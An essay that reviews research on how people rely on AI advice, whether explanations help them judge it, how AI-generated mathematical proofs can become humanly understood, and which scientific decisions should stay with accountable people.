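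Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to override the AI. That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If people mostly keep their own answers and use the AI to correct a few, they will score somewhat higher than they would alone. This is enough to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone when the person is the more accurate of the two, but often not when the AI is. People who are equally good at judging advice can therefore appear to succeed in one experiment and fail in another.

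The experiments varied greatly, and most asked people to choose between fixed options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance. The analysis also excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. Still, if the pattern holds, giving a person the final say over a much stronger system will often make its answers less accurate. The experiments measured only performance on the task, so they can't show whether what people gain by staying involved justifies the loss of accuracy.

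Combined human-AI scores are lower partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead a doctor to miss a cancer that she would have found without the AI. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people who view AI favourably are more likely to rely on it too much. But people also rely on AI too little. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants who knew that their AI assistant was 90% accurate were right only 65% of the time, although copying it would have made them right 90% of the time. When the experimenters falsely described a 60% accurate assistant as 90% accurate, people agreed with it more often.

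*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance case by case. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they provide little evidence of how experts would behave.

### Do explanations help?

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations, which many researchers had hoped would help people catch an AI's mistakes, made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance but takes effort, and that the value of explanations also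 depends on the effort needed to use them, a point Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues made in 2023. For example, a line drawn through a maze can expose a wrong answer because it is easy to follow, while a list of the words that most influenced a verdict on a hotel review does not let anyone check the verdict.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge 16 hotel reviews before and after seeing a program's verdicts. The program was 86% accurate in general, but half of the verdicts shown were wrong by design. For some participants, the program also explained its verdicts by highlighting the words that had influenced it. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% without, 69.5% with). This is one of the more favourable results, but the final judgments of participants with highlighting were right only 56.3%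 of the time.

Other kinds of explanation involve a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only the important features. They also rejected incorrect advice less often than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but did not help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. This measure can rise simply because people follow a mostly accurate system more often.

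Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's written reasoning helps people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned money for correctly judging which answers were right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
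|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI's full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only its answer. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points with either full reasoning or arguments on both sides, and only 6 points with the answer alone. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference. Two-sided arguments, a simple relative of debate between AI systems, may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful, since people accepted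 47% of wrong answers rather than 54%. But that difference is only about seven judgements, because each group had just 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them.

Seeing the AI's reasoning did more harm to people who had information the AI lacked. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict which job candidates a company would hire. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had each candidate's scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality, which mattered most, and the experimenters told them that the AI lacked it. Participants then agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning and about 81.5% with it. The extra score made their decisions more accurate by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning,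 but only by 15 to 16 points with it. Showing one line of reasoning had about the same effect as showing three.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, offer an explanation but no experiment. They argue that written reasoning makes a system look like a thinker, and so like something a person could defer to, but that people defer only if they also see the system as more capable than themselves. They would actively discourage people from asking AI models for their reasons. This advice seems too strong for people who have no other basis for judging an answer, like the graduates with the exam problems. It is more sensible for people like the recruiters, who should give weight to their own knowledge.

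### Treating AI as a predictive authority

People may give an AI authority before they have any evidence that it is accurate. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this with a game based on Newcomb's paradox. A participant takes either box B alone or both boxes, A and B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that she would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The prediction is fixed before she chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking box B alone.

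When participants believed that an AI had made the prediction, 41% to 45% of them took only box B, compared with 15% to 26% when they believed that a random device had decided what was in the box. No AI had predicted anything, and nobody had told the participants how accurate its predictions were. Believing that an AI had made the prediction raised the share who took only box B by 15 to 30 percentage points. Naito and Shirado overstate this effect when they say that over 40% treated AI as a predictive authority, because some people took only box B even with the random device.

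Some philosophers would defend taking only box B on the grounds that a person's choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. With these amounts of money, however, that defence works only if the AI's accuracy, p, is above two-thirds (3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)). In the larger of the two experiments, participants put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took only box B did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both did. Many of those who took only box B therefore seem to have given the AI more authority than their own estimate of its accuracy justified.

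In another experiment, participants played the game five times and were told after each round whether the AI had been right. For one group, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% of them still took only box B, although the system had been wrong every time they did so. But the share who took both boxes grew over the five rounds. Across this group and another, for which the system always predicted box B alone, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. A system's track record can thus improve because people adapt to it, not because it gets better. The tendency is not unique to AI, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect in written scenarios.

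### Learning without feedback

People usually learn how far to rely on something by finding out when it was wrong. In an example from Lack and colleagues, someone whose washing machine always runs longer than estimated soon learns to allow for the extra time.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without such feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, for the wrong answer every time, or for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure what participants had learned about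 the chatbot.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation were persuaded 67% of the time by a chatbot that was always right and 21% of the time by one that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. People apparently learned nothing about the reliability of the chatbot that was always wrong, even after four conversations with it. People in a preliminary test answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so participants probably had little independent basis for judging the advice, much like someone facing a proof they can't understand.

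Feedback mainly lowered people's reliance on the chatbot, which was high at first and fell after it made mistakes. Good advice did little to raise their reliance further. A record of four right answers could also help a chatbot persuade people of something false. Some bias in favor of AI may remain even after plenty of feedback. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people who had seen results from 16 sets of problems still rated AI agents as slightly more accurate than humans who had done equally well.

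Five conversations are not many, and real chatbots are rarely wrong every time. A chatbot that is usually right should be even harder to judge without feedback, because there are fewer errors to notice. Nobody can give feedback on a result that nobody can check. Formal proofs are an exception because a proof checker responds at once, whereas people must wait years to check a prediction about the next decade. AI systems that do research often lack feedback too. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that ran a complete research loop by themselves. Only one, which predates language models, had its results checked by an outside measurement as the loop ran.

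### What can stand in for feedback?

People can look at the system's record on questions they can check. This record tends to overstate the system's accuracy, because the features that make a question quick to check often also make it easy to answer. Suppose a system gets 99% of questions right if an expert can check them in a minute, 95% if checking takes a day and 85% if it takes a month. If experts check 900 quick questions, 90 that take a day and 10 that take a month, its overall record is 98.5%. The trend suggests that it would get fewer than 85% right on questions that nobody can check. Claims that people can check later, like the prediction of Goldman's eclipse, are better evidence, but the record is still misleading if people's behaviour helped make the claims come true, as in the game with the boxes.

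Planting errors in AI results measures how well people check them, not how accurate the AI is. Suppose someone secretly adds 20 errors to a set of AI results, and a reviewer finds 16 of them, along with 8 errors the AI made. If she catches both kinds equally often, the AI made about 10 errors (8 / 0.8), and she missed about 2 of them. But people can only plant errors they understand, and the AI's own errors may be much harder to see. If she catches only 20% of those, the AI made about 40, and she missed about 32.

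The number of planted errors also matters. Schemmer and colleagues made half of their program's verdicts wrong so that they could measure both kinds of mistake. A reviewer who sees that many errors will probably be more alert than one whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases, so a good score on planted errors is only weak evidence that a reviewer will catch real ones. A bad score is more informative, because a reviewer who misses half of the errors that people knew how to plant is unlikely to do better with errors that nobody knows how to describe.

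People can also ask several AI systems and see whether they agree, but agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right if the systems make the same mistakes, which they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, including one on which they all chose the same wrong answer.

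Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and 6 of the questions they miss are the same. If they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time, only slightly better than the 90% for either model alone. If their errors were independent, it would be right 99.6% of the time. Agreement may become even weaker evidence as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

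Using models from different companies does not necessarily solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared one OpenAI model with three Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models missed six of them, and an OpenAI and an Anthropic model sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample was too small to show that this happened more often than by chance. A user's agreement with an AI can also mislead her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already accept its conclusion.

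In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find out which model was best, and a user without those answers might have picked a worse one. The result therefore does not show that people should always prefer a single model to a vote.

Disagreement between AI systems is more useful than agreement because it proves that at least one system is wrong, even if nobody knows the answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A lawyer who looked up every question on which any two models disagreed would have caught nearly all the errors, though she might have had to look up a great many. If nobody can check a result, people cannot look up the answer, but they can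 still withhold belief when the systems disagree.

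## Knowing that something is true without understanding why

Even when an AI system's result has passed every check and people are right to believe it, they may have no idea why it is true. A simple theorem shows what they are missing. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 4², or 16. A person who learns from a proof checker that this holds for every n knows that it is true. Another person can see why by picturing n² dots in a square. To make the square one dot wider and taller, she adds n dots along one side, n along the next and 1 in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. She can use the same idea to work out that enlarging a cube from side n to side n + 1 takes three layers of n² small cubes, three rows of n and one corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 in total. Knowing only that the theorem was true would not have helped her do this.

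### What understanding adds to knowledge

Many philosophers connect understanding with abilities like hers. Duncan Pritchard argues that people can gain knowledge from someone else's word but have to grasp a thing themselves to understand it. Finnur Dellsén describes understanding as grasping how to correctly explain or predict some part of the world. In 2016 he argued that science progresses when understanding grows, against Alexander Bird's view that it progresses when knowledge accumulates. On Bird's view, the hundreds of theorems that AI systems have proved since September 2026 count as progress as soon as someone verifies them. Heidari and Mohseni write that on Dellsén's view, these theorems are only potential progress until people can explain and build on them.

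Henk de Regt thinks understanding depends on scientists' skills. He thinks a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. Someone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

Catherine Elgin adds that an account can help people understand something without being strictly true. The simplest model of a gas falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps physicists understand gases better. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends simplified explanations of AI models in a similar way, provided that researchers test the explanations and state their limits. This condition matters because Oh also cites evidence that many popular explanation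 methods do no better than picking features at random.

### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. C. Thi Nguyen argues that a feeling of clarity works as a signal to stop inquiring. A conspiracy theory can produce this feeling by explaining everything neatly, so people stop asking questions too early.

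Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could create illusions of understanding in science, leaving scientists producing more research but understanding less. Researchers might think they understand a phenomenon because an AI system predicts it well. They might also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with AI tools.

The best protection is to test what people can do instead of asking whether they understand. Heidari and Mohseni say that members of a research community should be able to explain a result, challenge and if necessary reject it, and continue the work without depending on a particular AI system.

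Number theorists have a good test of this kind for the Riemann proof. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that has a symmetry like the zeta function's but also has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail when applied to their function. A mathematician who understands the proof should be able to say where it fails, while one who has only read a fluent summary may feel just as confident without being able to answer.

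### Thurston on what proofs are for

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the view that proofs exist to help people understand. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treated proving theorems as one part of the answer. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners at computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list of answers.

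Thurston also writes that specialists can often explain a new proof to one another in minutes, while an audience from the same subfield needs an hour's talk, and the written version takes 15 or 20 pages and hours or days to read. He could explain parts of one of his proofs to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. A claim that people understand a proof is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people.

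Thurston's own early career shows that correct results can reduce understanding. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but few people could follow the style in which he published them. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, saying that Thurston was "cleaning it out". By 1994 he thought that few people still understood the subject as well as its specialists once had. He believed that good questions remained, and that people left because the proofs were hard to learn and there seemed to be little credit left to win. This is one man's recollection, but the same problem could arise with AI systems, which now produce results much faster than he did and often in a less readable form.

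Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this, and that he never fully published the proof in question. He therefore had a personal reason to say that written proofs matter less than shared ideas. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answer that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. This is fair, because people who cannot ask the discoverer need a proof they can work through alone.

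One of Thurston's claims is out of date. He wrote that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and that formal proofs were "mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Lean can now establish that a theorem is correct even when nobody has thought about the ideas, so the case for understanding a proof has to rest on benefits other than certainty.

### Heidari and Mohseni's case for human understanding

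To isolate those other benefits, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that gives correct answers but never explains them. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will still hold as AI improves. They then ask whether people would still have a reason to do science, and answer that science aims at "durable, collective human understanding" in the service of human ends. This understanding is collective because no one person has to understand everything, and durable because each generation has to pass on the ability to understand.

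They give three reasons why this understanding matters:

- It is worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it.
- People who understand a result can foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they rely on.
- A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

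The argument about failure varies in strength from case to case. It is weak for a formally verified theorem, where the remaining danger is mostly a wrong statement or definition. It is strong for a gene released into wild mosquitoes, because nobody could recall it and people would have to foresee the failure. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people can still be needed to spot errors even if AI is more accurate than they are, because the assumption of accuracy concerns competence, not alignment, and a system that is accurate on familiar questions may fail on new ones. Confirming the system's accuracy and aims requires a check that does not depend entirely on the system. That check can sometimes be a clinical trial, which requires people to understand trials but not how the drug works.

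The argument from self-government is too strong as stated. Patients can contest a drug by showing that it harms people, even if nobody knows how it works. They do need to understand what the drug does to them and what the alternatives are.

From these reasons Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

1. **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
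2. **Human direction.** Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The result of the test depends on the task. In a systematic review of earlier studies, the understanding lies mainly in combining the findings, so AI may search for and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with AI changes the research itself. Checking whether results can be reproduced is the easiest task to delegate, as long as people already understand the work. Students should do more by hand until they are competent.

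The test's implication for the Riemann proof is less clear, because Heidari and Mohseni do not say how long a community may take to understand a result. Nobody understood the proof on the day Alpöge released it, but within twelve days Olga Holtz had put its central argument into six pages. Handing this task to Claude failed the test if the community has to understand a result immediately, but may have passed if the community only has to be able to understand it eventually. Even then, nobody could have known in advance that it would pass.

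### Labelling what nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni expect AI to verify findings faster than people can understand them. They would require papers to disclose unexplained results and any reliance on them, and they want funders and universities to treat explaining such results as research in its own right. This work should begin with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people choose to pursue.

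Mathematicians already do something similar to the rule about reliance. For decades they proved theorems that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and stated that condition in the theorem. They can now drop the condition. Under the proposed rule, they would instead say that the theorem depends on a result that is verified but not yet understood, while that remains true. Early work on the Navier–Stokes result shows why this might be useful. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), two follow-up papers took OpenAI's theorem as stated and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof.

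Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, which makes the labels crude. People who only feel that they understand a result will also sincerely label it as understood. Heidari and Mohseni think colleagues can catch these false claims by questioning authors in reviews, talks and examinations. Their own paper would be a good candidate for such questioning, because Heidari discloses that she took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions with minor changes. By their standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can explain and defend the test without Claude.

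### Are reliable results enough?

The opposing view is that science owes society reliable results, and that explanations are worth paying for only when they lead to more of them. Its defenders could argue as follows:

1. The public pays for science because it wants things it can use, such as treatments, forecasts and safe bridges.
2. A reliable result provides these whether or not anyone can explain it.
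3. The people and money that go into explaining such a result could produce other reliable results instead.
4. So society should pay for an explanation only if it makes results more reliable or more useful.

Suppose research done entirely by AI would find a drug three years sooner than research that people can follow, and the drug would prevent half of the 20,000 deaths a disease causes each year. Waiting for the slower research would mean 30,000 more deaths. Someone can value understanding and still find that unacceptable. Oh adds that society already accepts judgements that human experts cannot fully explain. If AI is better at every scientific task, as Heidari and Mohseni assume, it may also be better at finding out why a result has failed.

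Heidari and Mohseni reply that under their labelling rules, doctors could use such a drug before anyone could explain it. They also argue that when people use what nobody understands, they lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. In an extreme case, human survival might depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on.

This answers the objection about using results but not the one about finding them, which is what the three years were spent on. To answer that second objection, Heidari and Mohseni offer an "urgent-need track", on which AI may do the whole investigation and interpretation. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose what they have done, and explaining the results must get priority later. Yet an ordinary cancer kills many people every year without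 being an exceptional emergency. Heidari and Mohseni concede that some loss remains, and say that their three reasons justify accepting it. They do not say how many lives understanding is worth, and for a treatment with good trial results and reversible effects, the opposing view seems stronger.

The case for accepting results without explanations is much weaker in pure mathematics, where people want more than to know whether a statement is true. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so learning that it is did not surprise them. In Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao explains that people prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A certificate without an explanation provides little of either.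 The public also pays for research on distant galaxies, which suggests that it wants more from science than useful products.

### Depending on people and depending on AI

Another objection is that scientists have always relied on things that only other people understand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that with an AI system there may be no human who understands, and so nobody to question. This is a real difference, but it will not matter to someone who thinks science needs only knowledge, not understanding.

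They make a similar reply to the point that science is always losing understanding, since few researchers can now do by hand what their statistical software does. In the past, they say, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers and teachers. Thurston's account of foliations shows that understanding can also disappear without AI. Still, AI can take over both the research and the checking, which earlier tools left to people.

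One could also count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would be part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science aims at *human* understanding because it serves human ends. That argument alone comes close to settling the question by definition. They argue more usefully that understanding has to pass from one member to another, which it does not do if it stays inside a machine. They also allow that communities might one day accept AI systems as accountable members. Even then, people would need to understand enough to act on what the systems had found, so it matters a great deal whether an AI system can teach people what it has learned.

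### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero developed many internal representations that correspond to human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

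They treated a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. When choosing a move, AlphaZero compares its preferred line of play with inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction along which the preferred line consistently scored higher than the inferior ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They wanted the direction to use as few of the network's numbers as possible. Such a direction may represent whatever led AlphaZero to choose the plan.

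Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating each concept and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared each remaining concept with the patterns of network activity produced by human games and by AlphaZero's own games, and dropped the 27.1% that did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

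The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each tried about four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

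| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The detour is worth the time it seems to waste because the pawn's new position weakens Black's king, so that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Players knew about provoking weaknesses, but sacrificing a queen for a long-term advantage goes against what they usually learn. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

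The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is modest. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the ordinary standard error for gains and losses spread this way is at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero if the true figure is close to 0.32, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

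Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They tested for this kind of explanation in the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. But the scoring may also have missed some learning, because grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played another.

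It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. They applied the ideas to new positions, which takes more than memory and, on de Regt's account, counts towards understanding. But nobody asked them to name the concepts or teach them to someone else, and Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them. Repeating the study on a commercial AI system would require access to its internal activity and probably to earlier versions of the system, and outsiders rarely have that access.

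### Turning a machine proof into one that people understand

A formal proof is easier to start understanding than a chess network because every step is written down. Shortening the proof helps, but only up to a point. Of the two shorter versions of the Riemann proof that Anthropic published, the one meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one. People need the important ideas to stand out, and a program that only removes lines may also remove the text that points them out. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained to NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not explain which parts were important and which were routine.

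Choosing better variables can make an idea easier to see. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the core of OpenAI's construction, a swirling flow that collapses towards a point, in variables with a physical meaning. The time left before the flow breaks down is τ, and q is the square of a length that shrinks to zero as τ does. The variable X = r²/(2q) measures the distance r from the axis relative to the shrinking core. On the middle plane, q equals τ, so a point that stays at X = 1 is about 0.14 from the axis when τ = 0.01 and 0.014 from it when τ = 0.0001. The core's shape hardly changes in the new coordinates, so a reader can study one shape instead of following the collapse over time. This covers only the leading part of the construction, and the rest of the proof has to control what it leaves out.

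Another approach is to divide the argument into separate tasks. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs self-similar solutions, which keep their shape as they shrink. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) then corrects the remaining error with rapidly oscillating pulses. A reader can get an outline of the argument from the subtitles alone.

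People may also find a simpler proof by changing the problem. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) concerns fluid in a porous material. Claude's first version stayed close to an earlier human proof and was too complicated. For the published version, the mathematicians supplied ideas for adapting that proof to a torus and left the delicate bookkeeping to Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The paper also announces two results that have been verified in Lean, with readable proofs to follow.

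### What people have learned from the 2026 proofs

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Mathematicians did learn that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit, but the theorem does not settle what happens without such a force.

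A related result from the month before was much easier to explain. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster described the main ideas of his work with Alpöge to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI too, but they were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand. Gamburd ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed, and places OpenAI's proof one step above Buckmaster and Alpöge's, since people can presumably still read it. He fears that AI will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because training rewards a proof for passing the checker whether or not it is readable. His account of the incentives is plausible, but no proof announced so far is known to be that intricate.

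Early readers of the quasi-Riemann proof, the October result on a weaker form of the hypothesis, recognized many of its ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that people had toyed with many of them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Mathematicians learned from the proof that their existing tools were stronger than they had thought. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof takes a completely different approach.

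Isolated details do little to help a reader understand why a result is true. IBTimes UK reports that one of Claude's contributions was to make the length of a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, equal to the square root of a quantity X. A reader can remember this without understanding why a shorter chain would fail.

Gamburd describes two tests that go further. In August 2026, Timothy Gowers asked whether AI could prove theorems by methods that are surprising at first but seem natural with hindsight. Mathematicians can judge that only after they have understood the proof. Peter Sarnak proposed giving an AI system no access to existing data or theory and asking it to prove the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement about number theory that people have already proved. He expects it to fail, because the known proof relies on theories that people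 built over generations. The Riemann proof does not test this, since Claude had learned from human mathematics. That may also make its proof easier to explain, because much of it should use terms that number theorists already know. They could begin with Holtz's six pages and look for the step that fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function.

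## Which decisions need human judgement

A decision needs judgement when no agreed procedure settles it. Once mathematicians understand the Riemann proof, they will still need judgement to decide what to work on next, because a proof checker cannot settle that. They also need it to decide whether the theorem was worth proving, though not to find out whether the proof compiles, since everyone accepts the checker's result. Which decisions need judgement can change. Chess players once had to judge who stood better in a complicated position, and now they use an engine.

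This definition of judgement isn't limited to people. An AI system that picks which of 1,000 compounds to test first is also deciding without an agreed procedure. Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegating research nevertheless requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. One reason could be that people judge better than AI, but better AI would undermine that reason. Another could be that people have a right to decide, which they would keep even if AI judged better.

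### Four decisions about one gene

In the example of the gene that would stop wild mosquitoes from carrying malaria, somebody first has to choose to work on this gene rather than on a vaccine or cheaper bed nets. That choice depends partly on which approach will succeed, and AI systems may come to forecast this better than people do. It also depends on which problem deserves the money, and the people who fund the research and the people who catch malaria have a claim to decide that.

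Next, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, for example how sure the researchers must be that the gene will stay in one species. Then the researchers have to interpret their results. If the altered mosquitoes in the cages die a little younger, the gene might be harmless, or it might disappear from the wild within a few years. Working out which is almost entirely a matter of skill. But whether to call a slight decline in mosquito-eating bats "ecological damage" depends partly on what people care about.

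Finally, somebody has to decide whether to release the mosquitoes. The case for a human decision rests most heavily on rights here. Suppose an AI system could predict, more accurately than nearby residents, whether they would be glad of the release ten years later. Its prediction would be a good reason for them to agree, but it would not count as their agreement. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient will be glad of an operation still has to ask her.

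This right belongs to the people who bear the consequences, or to their representatives, not to human beings in general. A biologist has no claim to decide for a village just because she is human and the AI is not. The right also has limits. A health official who blocks an effective vaccine on a whim harms other people, who can reasonably object that he decided badly.

People can also exercise the right to decide without deciding every case. A hospital board could set the standard of evidence for a routine treatment and let an AI system apply it to thousands of patients. This turns a judgement into a procedure, but the board keeps the right to decide as long as it can find out how the procedure is working and change it.

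### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough.
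3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People should demand much stronger evidence for the first.

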